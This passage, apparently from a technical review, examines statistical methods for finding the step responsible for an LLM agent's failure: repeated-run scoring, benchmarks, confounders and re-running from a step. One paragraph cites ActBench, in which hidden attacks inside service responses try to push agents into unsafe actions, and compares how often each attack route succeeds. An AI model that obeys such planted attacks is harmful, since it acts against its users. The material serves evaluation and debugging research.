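Nearly all of the method's advantage comes from Magentic-One, where the full score found 24 of the 58 labelled steps. Random choice would find two or three. None of the GPT-4o versions exceeded 8.8%. Ge and colleagues suggest that longer logs give the method more behaviour to compare, but accuracy did not rise steadily with length. On Magentic-One, it was lowest for runs of up to 11 steps, highest for runs of 12 to 37, and lower again for longer runs. This pattern is tentative because the 58 runs were divided into five groups.

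### What produces the hits

The repeated-run method's lead on long runs may come partly from how the test counts hits. GPT-4o has to name one step, whereas the repeated-run method names a step type, which can cover several steps of the same run. If 12 of a run's 40 steps are the same kind of search, naming that type would be right 30% of the time even if the experts had placed their label at random. The full score favours step types that repeat often. A rule that always names the most repeated step type would therefore be a fairer baseline than random choice, but Ge and colleagues don't report one.

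Tests of the score's components also suggest that repetition matters a great deal. The full score found 54 of the labelled steps, while plain Kulczynski2 found 39. Removing either of the two agent factors lowered the full score's total to 51. Removing the repetition factor, apparently together with the decayed counts, lowered it to 43.

The full score's accuracy also depends on its decay setting, $\lambda$. Of the 184 failures, it ranked the responsible step first in 47 at $\lambda = 0.65$, 54 at the default of 0.9, and 46 at 1. Since the default was among the best values on these same failures, its accuracy on new ones will probably be slightly lower.

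#### Fewer repeats

Ge and colleagues reran the analysis with random samples of the 20 repeats, drawing five samples of each size. The average number of correct steps was 46.0 with five repeats, 47.6 with ten and 50.8 with 15. Accuracy was still rising at 20, so more repeats might help.

The results with five repeat runs were surprisingly good, given that so few runs can rarely distinguish a real association from coincidence. The full score with five repeat runs even beat plain Kulczynski2 with 20. Much of the full score's accuracy may therefore come from what the agent repeated within the original run, which the score can use without any successful runs for comparison. Testing the score with no repeat runs would show how much, but the smallest number tested was five.

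#### Why Tarantula collapsed

With Tarantula, the method found only four of the 184 labelled steps. Ge and colleagues attribute this to tasks on which no run succeeded. Ties could also make the method miss steps when some runs succeed, because a failed run will often contain several step types that appear in no successful run, and Tarantula gives them all its top score.

We therefore can't infer from Tarantula's collapse how many tasks had mixed outcomes, and Ge and colleagues don't report that number. Knowing it would help in interpreting the 29.3%, because the method has no successes to compare with when every run of a task fails.

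#### Cost

Analyzing a failure took 105 minutes on average, but it took 38 minutes for CaptainAgent and 248 for Magentic-One. The method helps most on the Magentic-One runs, where running the task 20 times took 136 minutes, extracting the steps from the logs took 103, and grouping them took nine.

Processing all 184 failures at the average rate would take about 320 hours, nearly four times the 84 hours the human experts spent labelling them. Computer time is usually cheaper than an expert's time, and the repeats can run in parallel. Still, a developer with one short failed run is probably better off reading it first.

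### Three smaller tests

Three June 2026 bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested related methods on repeated runs of HyperAgent. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified, so the software's own tests determined whether each run passed. But nobody had labelled the responsible steps, so all three theses used a language model as the judge.

Nguyen ranked HyperAgent's roles on five tasks with 20 runs each. The judge named the role or roles at fault in each failed run, and the role it named most often was treated as the correct answer for that task. Counting messages that resembled the final code put the correct role first on three of the five tasks. Counting all messages did so on one task, and counting only messages in the last tenth of each run did so on at most two.

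Three out of five is better than chance with ten roles to choose from, but it is the best result from several versions, on very few tasks. None of the five rankings from that version had the same top three roles as the judge's. Matching all three is a strict test, since a random set of three would match only one time in 120.

More runs did not steadily improve Nguyen's results. When the method counted all messages, Ochiai identified the right role on two tasks with 10 or 15 runs per task, but on only one with 20. A difference of one task could easily be due to chance. Nguyen suggests that the judge's labels may become less consistent as it reads more runs. In the worked example, the judge blamed nine of the ten roles at least once across 11 failed runs, and the role it blamed most often was at fault in only five of them. HyperAgent may have failed in many different ways, or the judge may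 have been guessing.

Schouwenaars used more runs, 342 in total, but only three tasks. A judge identified the faults in each task, and the score was the share of them that the ranking recovered, averaged over the tasks. When each run was divided into 39 time windows, the top entry recovered 27.8% of the faults, compared with 1.4% without windows and 2.9% for a weighted random ranking. A perfect top entry would have recovered only 31.9%, because each task had several faults. The top ten entries recovered 52.8% with windows and 34.5% without.

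Schouwenaars chose the number of windows using the same three tasks that produced these results, and warns that it may not suit other tasks. With three other ways of dividing the runs, the top entry was correct in between 0% and 10% of cases. An entry counted as correct if it named the right role and kind of action. If the planner gave ten instructions and one was wrong, "planner, instruction" counted as correct, although a developer would still have to find the bad instruction.

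#### A four-step pattern and its missing runs

Duminică tested whether the top-ranked pattern contains the mistake that started the failure. For the 186 runs of one task, the top-ranked pattern was "request, plan, act, failed check". The judge found that mistake inside the pattern in 27 of 42 failed runs (64.3%), and in none of 42 randomly chosen windows of the same length.

The figure of 42 doesn't fit the scores reported for the pattern. If the pattern occurred in 42 of the 71 failed runs and in no successful run, its Ochiai score would be at most $\sqrt{42/71} = 0.77$ and the difference in rates at most 59 percentage points, but the thesis reports 0.79 and 63 points. Both reported figures would fit if the pattern occurred in 45 failed runs and one successful run, or in 46 failed runs and two successful ones. In that case, the judge's results are missing three or four failed runs. Including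 them would put the share between 59% and 67%, so the discrepancy hardly changes the finding.

The comparison with random windows is a bigger problem. The judge's prompt included whether a window held the top-ranked pattern or was selected at random, which may have influenced its answers. The top pattern also always starts at the beginning of the run, because only the initial task description is labeled "request" in HyperAgent's logs. An initial mistake is more likely there than in a random later section. A fairer test would compare the top pattern's window with other early windows, without telling the judge which one the method had chosen.

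Duminică also ran this check on failures pooled from different tasks. The judge found the initial mistake in the top pattern in 68.4% of the MetaGPT runs that contained that pattern and 63.4% of the AG2 runs, compared with 15.3% and 20.9% for random windows. For HyperAgent, it did so in only two of nine runs. The same problem with the prompt affects all these figures. Even when the top pattern does contain the mistake, there are still four steps to examine.

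### Disagreement about the right answer

All three theses measure agreement with a language-model judge, and such judges often disagree with one another. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* had four recent models label failed runs of coding agents. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. Of the two newest judges, one reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs and the other in all ten. A judge can apparently find something to criticise in almost any run, whether or not it affected the outcome. The study also restarted agents from points within the failed runs. For 66% of the labels, the estimated chance of success did not fall at the step the judge had blamed.

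Human labels are more credible but not certain, since Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure of many of theirs. The logs may also lack the information needed to identify the responsible step. Chen, Wang and colleagues object in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that existing benchmarks record only agents' outputs and omit the inputs and context that developers use when debugging. If an agent leaves a fact out of its answer, such a log may not show whether the agent overlooked the fact or never received it.

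Researchers also use the same labels with different definitions of the responsible step. Zhang and colleagues defined it as the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) instead describes it as the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. In the fish-bag run, the first definition points to step 3. But if a good query at step 21 could still have rescued the task, the run was still recoverable after step 3, and the second definition points to step 21 or later.

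*DeFA* (2026), which tests another attribution method, allows for this uncertainty by also reporting how often an answer falls within one or three steps of the label. This is useful because a developer who starts reading two steps too early will probably still find the mistake. Ge and colleagues report only how often the responsible step ranked first, so their results don't show how often it ranked second or third.

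#### Errors injected on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by causing the error themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way, including runs by single agents. To make each one, researchers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, inject an error at a chosen step, and let the agent continue. They keep the run only if the error turns success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. The label is therefore based on an observed change in outcome, although *DeFA* notes that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

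Injected errors can be too easy to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step on its own. On runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, the classifier found the injected error in all 311 cases, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found only 58.8%. On smolagents, another system in the benchmark, the classifier found 95.2%.

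The faulty step was even easier to identify in ALFAgent's logs because the injection process left no written reasoning after it. Choosing the last step with reasoning was correct in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the steps after the faulty one, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without this training fell by at most nine.

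These problems are particularly relevant to single agents. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the single-agent runs in *Who&When Pro* because existing methods already get nearly all of them right. ALFAgent and smolagents are single-agent systems, so some of those high scores may come from detecting traces of the injection rather than finding ordinary mistakes.

Results on injected errors may not carry over to natural ones either. Xu and Gao also studied AFTraj, a benchmark whose test set has 108 injected errors and 55 natural failures. A word-based classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two tied overall at 50.3%, so a different mix of injected and natural failures would have put one of them ahead.

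Injected errors are also a poor fit for the repeated-run method, which relies on a mistake recurring. If researchers inject a bad search into one run and then repeat the task normally, the agent has no reason to make that search again. The search would appear in one failed run and be absent from the others, however clearly it caused the original failure. A suitable benchmark would need a fault that affects many runs without always causing failure. For example, researchers could add to the agent's standing instructions a misleading sentence that it follows in some runs and ignores in others.

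### Methods that need only the failed run

Attribution methods that read a single log have improved since Ge and colleagues tested GPT-4o. Some rely on training. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B trained on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps. Given a new log, it writes out its reasoning and names the decisive error. It doesn't need repeated runs, but training it requires labelled failures.

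*DCFA* uses existing models without further training. A model lists possible mistakes, draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and considers how correcting a step would affect later steps and the final answer. *DCFA* reports up to 8.27% better step accuracy on Who&When than the best earlier methods it tested. However, it uses the task's correct answer, while the repeated-run method needs only a pass or fail verdict.

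Newer general-purpose models also do reasonably well on other benchmarks. In Xu and Gao's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro found the faulty turn in 60.7% of AFTraj failures, including 54.5% of the natural ones. Always choosing the fourth turn would have been right in 25.8%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 29.3% on Who&When, because the tasks, labels and ways of giving an answer differ. Given these results, though, GPT-4o is a poor guide to how well current models can find the faulty step by reading a failed run, so Ge and colleagues' results leave open whether 20 repeats would still beat a current model that reads the run once.

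Other methods use past failures without rerunning the task. Wang and colleagues' survey describes ErrorProbe, which stores confirmed diagnoses for later use, and CORRECT, which condenses recurring failures into reusable patterns. These should help most when a new failure resembles an old one, but repeated runs can be useful even for an unfamiliar failure if the agent sometimes succeeds.

A developer can combine reading a log with repeating the task. Schouwenaars proposes using measures from software debugging to help a language model judge a run. The developer could give the model the failed run's log and the four counts for that run's highest-ranked steps. The counts could show, for example, that a file error that looks serious in the log was just as common in successful runs.

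## Why a step that goes with failure may not cause it

A step can rank first, pass a significance test on fresh runs and still have no effect on the outcome. The four counts show only how often steps and outcomes occurred together, and different causes can produce the same counts. Baah (2012), in *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization*, analysed the usual suspiciousness formulas for software. He concluded that they find the program elements most associated with failure, which may not be the ones that caused it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, similarly argue that labelling the logs of finished agent runs cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it.

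### Symptoms of an earlier mistake

A mistake often causes later steps that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a coding agent connects its program to the wrong database, gets strange results and spends several steps printing them. Printing results will be common in failed runs and rare in successful ones, but an agent that skipped the printing would still be using the wrong database.

*Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (Liblit, Naik and colleagues, 2005) gives a short example in the programming language C. A variable `f` should hold the address of some data. If `f` is empty, the program sets another variable, `x`, to 0 and then crashes when it tries to use `f`. Every run in which `x` is 0 at the line that uses `f` crashes, so this condition predicts failure perfectly. But changing `x` wouldn't prevent the crash, because the program reaches that line only when `f` is already empty.

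A symptom can score higher than the mistake that caused it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 of 20 runs. In two of them it notices early and succeeds, and in the other eight it carries on, gets an error message and fails. No other runs fail. The mistake has an Ochiai score of 0.89 because it also occurs in two successes, while the error message scores 1 because it occurs in every failure and no successes. Long runs may contain many such symptoms. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact or wrong tool call can lead to a cascade of failures that makes the original error hard to find.

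Blaming the earliest suspicious step can also be wrong, because a later step sometimes ruins a good edit. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 914 failed runs in which a coding agent edited the right functions but still produced a wrong fix. In 97 of them, the agent made an edit that resembled the reference fix, then overwrote or corrupted that edit. In five of those 97, the earlier version matched the reference fix exactly and passed the tests when the researchers submitted it.

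### Confounders

Like task difficulty, an event early in a run can be a confounder if it makes both a later step and failure more likely. In an invented example, an agent runs one task 100 times and misreads the instructions at the start of 50 runs. It fails in 80% of the runs with a misreading and 20% of the others. It also does extra searching in 80% of the runs with a misreading and 20% of the others, but the searching has no effect on the outcome.

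| | Runs with extra searching | Of these, failed | Runs without it | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the instructions | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Read them correctly | 10 | 2 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All runs | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

Overall, runs with extra searching fail 68% of the time and runs without it fail 32% of the time. The gap disappears once we separate the runs by whether the agent misread the instructions. The gap arose only because 40 of the 50 runs with extra searching began with a misreading, compared with 10 of the 50 without.

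Collecting more runs would not help. Fisher's test already gives a p-value below 0.001, and 1,000 runs in the same proportions would give a far smaller one, even though the searching would still be harmless.

*Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) explains the usual correction, which is to compute the difference separately for each level of the confounder and then take a weighted average. Here both differences are zero, so the average is too. But this works only if the developer knows about the misreading and has labeled the runs where it occurs. The misreading may appear only in the model's reasoning, which logs don't always include. Some confounders aren't steps, such as a slow website, which can cause both retries and timeouts.

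Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a related problem in real data from ActBench, a collection of agent runs in which hidden attacks try to provoke unsafe actions. The attack came through a response from a service in 84.6% of the labelled tasks and in 84.9% of the 9,199 runs in which an attack worked. The second figure alone would make service responses look especially dangerous. After adjustment for the kinds of behaviour and attack, the odds of an attack working were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for the other route, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore don't show that either route is more dangerous.

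### Recovery attempts

A helpful step can look harmful if the agent takes it mostly when something has already gone wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 runs hit a problem installing software. The agent reads the documentation in 30 of these runs, and 15 of them fail. It doesn't read the documentation in the other 10, and 9 of them fail. The remaining 60 runs have no such problem, the agent never reads the documentation, and 6 fail. Overall, 50% of the runs where the agent reads the documentation fail, compared with 21% of the runs where it doesn't. But among runs with the installation problem, the failure rate is 50% when the agent reads the documentation and 90% when it doesn't.

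Half of the runs in which the agent reads documentation fail, compared with 15 of the 70 in which it doesn't (21%), so the step looks suspicious. Among runs with the installation problem, however, 50% fail with the step and 90% fail without it. A developer who acted on the ranking and discouraged the agent from reading documentation would probably cause more failures. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, task difficulty produced a similar reversal in the link between run length and failure.

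Retries could easily be mistaken for a cause of failure. In the Toolathlon runs that Lee analysed, agents retried a failed tool in about 47% of error events, in both successful and failed runs. A simple count of retries could still link them to failure if failed runs contained more errors.

### Faults present in every run

Comparing failed and successful runs can miss a mistake that the agent makes in every run. Suppose a task asks for a volume in cubic metres, and the agent never checks the unit of the figure it copies. It passes if it happens to open a page that uses cubic metres, and fails if the page uses litres. "Did not check the unit" is true of every run, so the difference between its rates in failed and successful runs is zero. Opening the page that uses litres will rank highest. Steering the agent away from that page would fix this task, but the agent would still be likely to make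 the same mistake on others.

A weaker version of this problem arises when a fault occurs in most runs but doesn't always cause failure. Bandyopadhyay (2013), in *Mitigating the Effect of Coincidental Correctness in Spectrum Based Fault Localization*, studied software tests that execute a faulty statement and still pass. Such tests make formulas such as Ochiai and Tarantula less effective. Agents probably produce many runs that contain a fault and still succeed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite MAST, a catalogue of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, for the finding that agents often fail to verify their work even in successful runs.

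A low score therefore doesn't show that a step is harmless. For example, skipping a check may be a serious weakness even if the agent skips it as often in successful runs as in failed ones.

### Several faults at once

An agent may fail the same task for several unrelated reasons. Suppose 30 of 60 runs fail because of three different mistakes, each of which causes ten failures and never occurs in a successful run. If only one of the mistakes existed, its Ochiai score would be 1. With all three, each scores 0.58 because it is missing from 20 of the 30 failures. A harmless planning step found in all 60 runs scores 0.71, so it ranks above all three mistakes. The difference in rates would still rank the mistakes first, but each would score 0.33 instead of 1.

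Software developers have the same difficulty. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) notes that fault localization works well when a few failing tests share one fault, but gets worse when there are several faults, particularly at finding those after the first.

When runs fail for different reasons, a vague condition can also rank near the top without identifying any particular bug. Liblit and colleagues observed that many Unix programs are more likely to hit some bug when the user sets many options, so a condition that indicates a long command can rank high. For an agent, "took more than 50 steps" could rank high in the same way.

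One remedy is to take the top-ranked condition, discard every run in which it was true, including the successful ones, and rank the conditions again using the remaining runs. Researchers tested this on MOSS, a plagiarism detector to which they had added nine bugs, using about 32,000 random inputs. The first eight conditions selected covered all seven bugs that caused failures.

Agent developers rarely have that many runs. In the 20-run web-research example, discarding the runs with the poor query leaves two failures and eight successes, which is too few for a second round. It may be more practical to fix the first fault, collect new runs and rank again.

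### Steps that are harmful only together

Suppose an agent sometimes saves its draft in a temporary folder and sometimes clears temporary folders before submitting. Either step is harmless alone, but together they delete the work. Each step occurs in 50 of 100 runs, and 25 runs contain both. Of those 25, 20 fail (80%). Another 25 runs contain only the first step, 25 contain only the second, and 25 contain neither. Five runs fail in each of these three groups (20%).

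Runs that save the draft in a temporary folder fail 50% of the time, compared with 20% for other runs. The figures are the same for runs that clear folders. The two steps together cause one severe fault, which preventing either step would remove, but a developer reading the ranking would see two moderate faults.

Scoring steps one at a time can miss failures caused by a combination of steps. If an agent renames a function, it must also update the code that calls it, and doing only one of these breaks the program. If runs are split equally among doing both, only the first, only the second, and neither, and nothing else causes failure, each step occurs equally often in failed and successful runs. No score based only on how many failed and successful runs include or omit a given step can then detect the problem.

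The developer can treat a pair of steps as its own step type. But 200 step types form 19,900 pairs, and testing them all would lower the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.0000025. With a few dozen runs, it is better to test only the pairs the developer has some reason to suspect.

### Lee's causal claim

Lee makes the most ambitious causal claim from repeated runs. The study compares runs within the 515 model-task pairs in Toolathlon that had mixed outcomes over three runs. The model and task are the same within a pair, so neither a weaker model nor a harder task can explain why one run failed. Lee attributes the remaining variation to random token sampling. Because tokens are sampled without information about which run will succeed, Lee treats the comparison as a natural experiment, in which treatments are assigned by chance rather than by a researcher.

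#### The measurements

For each task, Lee defined a usual set of tools, $C$, containing every tool that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. If a run uses the set of tools $T$, its adherence is

$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}.$$

This is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It equals 1 if the run uses exactly the usual tools and falls if the run omits one or adds another.

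In the main analysis, Lee built the usual set only from other companies' or families' models, so that no run helped define the standard used to judge it. This was possible for 488 of the pairs. Average adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs of the same pair (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). Successful runs were closer to the usual set than failed runs in 59.8% of pairs.

Lee then checked whether the gap depended on how the analysis was set up:

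| Version of the analysis | Concern it addresses | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All successful runs define the usual set | Starting point | 0.082 |
| Leave out the model's own runs | A run helps define its own standard | 0.067 |
| Leave out the model's whole family | Related models share habits | 0.060 |
| Use only tools not named after the task's subject | The usual tools are obvious | 0.036 |
| Adjust for run length | Longer runs use more tools | 0.053 |
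| Leave out the most influential task | One task drives the result | 0.050 |
| Change the 50% cut-off to between 40% and 70% | The cut-off is arbitrary | 0.055 to 0.062 |

The gap remained statistically significant in every version. Lee also measured the gap partway through the runs, using 454 pairs. It was indistinguishable from zero after 10% of a run (−0.002), 25% (0.011) and 50% (0.012). It was 0.015 after 75% and 0.039 at the end.

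An unusual tool call also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual, against a baseline rate of 18.1%. Lee concludes that failing runs drift away from a working approach as each deviation makes the next more likely, and rejects the idea that one early mistake decides the outcome.

#### Random runs, but not random steps

Random sampling makes runs comparable at the start, but it doesn't make the runs that later use unusual tools comparable with those that don't, because tool choices depend on what has already happened in the run. For example, an unlucky token may cause a misreading at step 2, which may then cause both the unusual tool use and the failure. In the confounder example, the extra searching would look harmful even if all 100 runs came from one model on one task with perfectly random sampling.

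Lee acknowledges that the study can't rule out an unobserved feature of a run that raises both adherence and success. The robustness checks make it hard to attribute the gap to circular definitions or run length, but they don't address this possibility. They also don't show whether unusual tools cause failure or failing agents turn to unusual tools.

The gap appears late, so it could be a symptom of failure or a cause of it. In one task that Lee describes, the agent had to create a GitHub milestone. The usual tools were one that fetches data, one that writes a file and one that declares the task finished. A successful run took six steps. A failed run made the same first five choices, then switched to fetching a web page, made another 32 unusual calls and stopped without writing the file.

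In that task, agents use two of the three usual tools when they are nearly done. A run that fetched the data and then stopped would have an adherence of one third, even if it never used an unusual tool. Failing to finish therefore lowers adherence, whatever the reason. In the full data, 0.024 of the final gap of 0.039 appears in the last quarter of the run, when agents normally make their finishing calls.

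The evidence against early mistakes is also weaker than it looks. The gap was statistically significant only at 75% of the run, but it had barely changed since 25%. Adherence also depends only on tool names. The poor and good searches in the fish-bag runs used the same kind of tool, so a poor search could decide a run without affecting adherence until much later. Lee's test of first tool calls has the same limitation. Runs that began with their pair's less common first tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, close to the average, but their first call could still have contained a bad query.

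The 22.7-point effect also doesn't show that deviations lead to failure. An agent that opens a website will often make several browser calls in a row, and an agent that runs into a problem may try several fixes. The effect was nearly as large in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points).

Lee's explanation may still be right for some runs, since late steps can do damage, as the overwritten fixes in Kim and colleagues' work show. But the Toolathlon data don't distinguish this explanation from the alternatives.

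#### The restart estimate

Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the 75% mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate comes from a statistical model, not from actual restarts. The model, a logistic regression, relates adherence to the probability of success. Lee used it to predict each run's chance of success at its actual adherence, then at the level that successful runs of the same pair had reached.

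The calculation therefore assumes that a restarted run would use tools as a successful run does, and that this would make it succeed. Lee calls the assumption conservative because it doesn't require perfect adherence. But an ordinary restart is simply another attempt, which may go no better than the average one. Across the 515 pairs, 763 of 1,545 runs succeeded (49.4%). If restarted runs did as well as that, the gain would be about 4.5 points, roughly half of Lee's estimate, and it could occur even if tool choice had no effect. (This is only a rough comparison, because selecting pairs for their mixed outcomes distorts their success rates.)

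To get stronger evidence, Lee proposes copying runs at the 75% mark, pushing some of the copies towards the usual tools, leaving the others alone and comparing the two groups' success rates.

### Comparing runs that reached the same situation

Without a new experiment, a developer can still remove some misleading associations by comparing only runs that reached the same point. Liblit and colleagues do this for programs with three quantities. Written for agent steps, they are

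$$\text{Failure} = \frac{f_1}{f_1+s_1}, \qquad \text{Context} = \frac{f_c}{f_c+s_c}, \qquad \text{Increase} = \text{Failure} - \text{Context}.$$

Here $f_c$ and $s_c$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs that reached the situation where the agent could take the step, whether or not it did. In the C example, every run that reaches the line about `x` crashes, so Failure and Context are both 1 and Increase is 0.

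Suppose an agent gets a "file not found" error in 20 of 40 runs, and 16 of those 20 fail. Four of the other 20 fail. After the error, the agent searches for the file by name in ten runs, eight of which fail. The search looks bad in an ordinary comparison, because 80% of runs with it fail, against 40% of runs without it. But runs with the error fail 80% of the time whether or not the agent searches, so the search's Increase is 0.

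Liblit and colleagues keep a condition only if the 95% confidence interval for its Increase lies entirely above zero. For Rhythmbox, a music player, this reduced 857,384 conditions to 537. They then repeatedly ranked the conditions and discarded runs, which left 15 conditions.

#### Adjusting for earlier influences

Runs that reach the same point can still differ in other ways. *Causal inference for statistical fault localization* (Baah, Podgurski and Harrold, 2010) addresses this with a program dependence graph, which shows which statements can affect others. The method applies the back-door criterion, a rule for choosing which earlier influences to hold constant so that no common cause links a statement to failure. A linear model then estimates how much executing the statement changes the chance of failure.

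Küçük and colleagues show how much adjustment can matter with a bug in Google's Closure Compiler, where a condition used "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Ochiai and DStar both tied the faulty condition with 23 other items and ranked it 17th. Their own method, UniVal, uses machine learning to predict how a run would have ended if a value had been different. UniVal ranked the faulty condition first among all conditions and fifth overall, and ranked a correct condition nested inside it 18th. When the researchers stopped adjusting the nested condition's score for the faulty condition, the nested condition rose to 14th and the faulty one fell to 16th.

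Agents have no equivalent of the dependence graph. A program's code limits which lines can affect which others, but a language model generates each step from its whole context, so almost anything earlier in the run may have influenced that step. A developer can therefore adjust only for confounders that someone has thought of and labelled.

#### Shared states in agent training

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses another version of this comparison to train agents. Its method, GiGPO, runs one task several times from the same starting point and looks for states that recur, such as a particular web page or room in a game. It then groups the actions the agent took from each recurring state and rewards those that led to better results than the others.

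In one example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, two runs reach the same page of search results. In the first run, the agent selects the second item, which is wrong, then goes back, selects the first item and succeeds. In the second, it moves to the next page of results and fails. GiGPO ranks selecting the first item above selecting the second, and both above moving to the next page.

It separates the two items only because it discounts later rewards. With a plain pass or fail verdict, both selections would count as steps from a successful run. A developer could instead use only the agent's last choice at each state, though this would miss harm from earlier choices.

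GiGPO's comparison is close to Increase with the sign reversed. It is exactly that if we use pass or fail outcomes, count each run once and leave out the scaling, because an action's average score is then the success rate after that action minus the success rate of all runs that reached the state.

Agents trained this way outperformed agents trained with a method that scores only whole runs, by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by more than 9% on WebShop. The comparisons must therefore be informative on average. But training combines many of them, so it can tolerate errors that would mislead a developer judging a single step.

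#### When few runs match

*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a comparison needs at least two visits to the same state, with different results. Software tests can have a similar gap, which Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2011) call a lack of overlap in *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*. If every agent that gets a certain error retries, we can't tell from the logs what would have happened without a retry.

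Matches are common in small simulated worlds. *GAGPO* (2026) reports that only 3.8 to 7.0% of sampled ALFWorld steps had no exact match. Counting steps can overstate how many states can be compared, though, because agents revisit a few states many times. In *Gated-BEPO* (2026), 80.8% of the recorded WebShop steps had enough support for a comparison, but only 27.5% of the distinct states did. Some repeat visits also come from a single run returning to the same state, which adds steps but no new runs. To avoid this problem, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) keeps a group of matching steps only if it includes at least three of the eight runs.

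Exact matches are much less likely on the open web, where small changes can make every page unique. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) imitated this by inserting adverts into WebShop pages, then treated two pages as the same if their similarity score exceeded 95%. With an advert inserted 60% of the time, agents succeeded on 77.4% of tasks with similarity matching and 75.3% with exact matching. This difference was no larger than the variation between repeated tests with different random seeds.

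A looser definition of the situation gives more matches but makes them less alike. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses two definitions for WebShop. The exact definition includes the page, search query, product and selected options. The coarse definition keeps the page but replaces details like the query and product with rougher information, such as how well the product fits the request. Coarse matches get a weight of 0.70 instead of 1.

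*Not Every User Says It All* has the agent summarise its own situation before each action, including what it is trying to do, which details it knows and how the last tool call ended. The summary doesn't have to be correct, as long as the agent writes the same thing in the same situation. But if the agent has misunderstood something, its summary could repeat the misunderstanding and hide it from a developer who is looking for it.

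#### When the histories differ

*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that even steps taken from the same environment state can have different histories, so the model receives different text before choosing its action. Comparing these steps can therefore give biased results. It would be better to compare steps that share both the state and the history, but they are rare and form small groups.

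Suppose all 100 runs in the example reach the same page of search results, and the agent then decides whether to search again. In half of the runs, the agent still misunderstands the task. Those runs will contain more searching and more failures, so matching runs on the page removes none of the confounding, and the gap between 68% and 32% remains.

Baah and colleagues (2011) call this kind of difference a lack of balance, and correct for it in software by matching tests that are alike in other respects. But agent runs diverge so early that they seldom have identical histories beyond the first steps. The practical way to get identical histories is to save one run at the step in question and continue it several times from there.

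## Testing a suspected step by re-running from it

A *continuation from a step* is a new run that keeps a recorded trajectory up to a chosen step and lets the agent go on from there. All continuations from one step share the same history, so an earlier misreading of the task can't explain why one group of them succeeds more often than another.

The test works as follows:

1. Pick a failed run that contains the suspected step, and restore the state just before it. This includes the files, web pages and databases the agent works on as well as the text in its context.
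2. Continue the run many times with the step kept as recorded.
3. Continue it equally many times with the step replaced.
4. Compare the two success rates.

Suppose a developer does this with the poor query in the web-research example. Three of 20 continuations succeed with the query kept, and 12 of 20 succeed with a better one. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of

$$0.45 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{20} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{20}} = 0.45 \pm 0.27,$$

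or roughly 18 to 72 points. The query clearly matters in this run, but the effect could be modest or very large. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many continuations.

Continuations that keep the suspected step are needed even though the original run failed, because a failed run may succeed on a second try with nothing changed. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, measured how often this happens in seven combinations of a multi-agent system and a benchmark. They took 50 failed and 50 successful runs of each, used a language model to mark local mistakes and write corrections, and continued each run with a mistake kept or corrected.

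In four of the seven combinations, the share of failed runs that succeeded when re-run was 23.0 to 46.2 percentage points higher with the mistake corrected than with it kept. The other three showed no clear effect. In one of those, a system solving maths problems from the GSMPlus benchmark, 49.4% of failed runs succeeded after a correction, but 42.1% succeeded with the mistake still in place. Successes did not reliably repeat either, as only 36.7% of Magentic-One's successful GAIA runs succeeded again when continued with the mistake kept.

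### What to put in the step's place

A developer can change a step in several ways, and each answers a different question.

| Change | Question it answers | In the fish-bag run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the step | Did the outcome depend on a choice the agent might have made differently? | Let the agent write the search at step 3 again |
| Substitute a chosen action | Would this particular action have helped? | Search for the paper's exact title |
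| Correct the agent's record | Does wrong information in the agent's context still do harm? | Before a later step, remove the wrong search results from the context |

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) implements all three as separate operations, and also has operations for replacing a tool's response and for switching to another model from that step on.

Resampling can miss a harmful step if the agent nearly always takes it. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent repeats the bad action, and let $a$ and $b$ be the success rates after a good and a bad action. Resampling then changes the success rate by only

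$$\big(qb + (1-q)a\big) - b = (1-q)(a-b).$$

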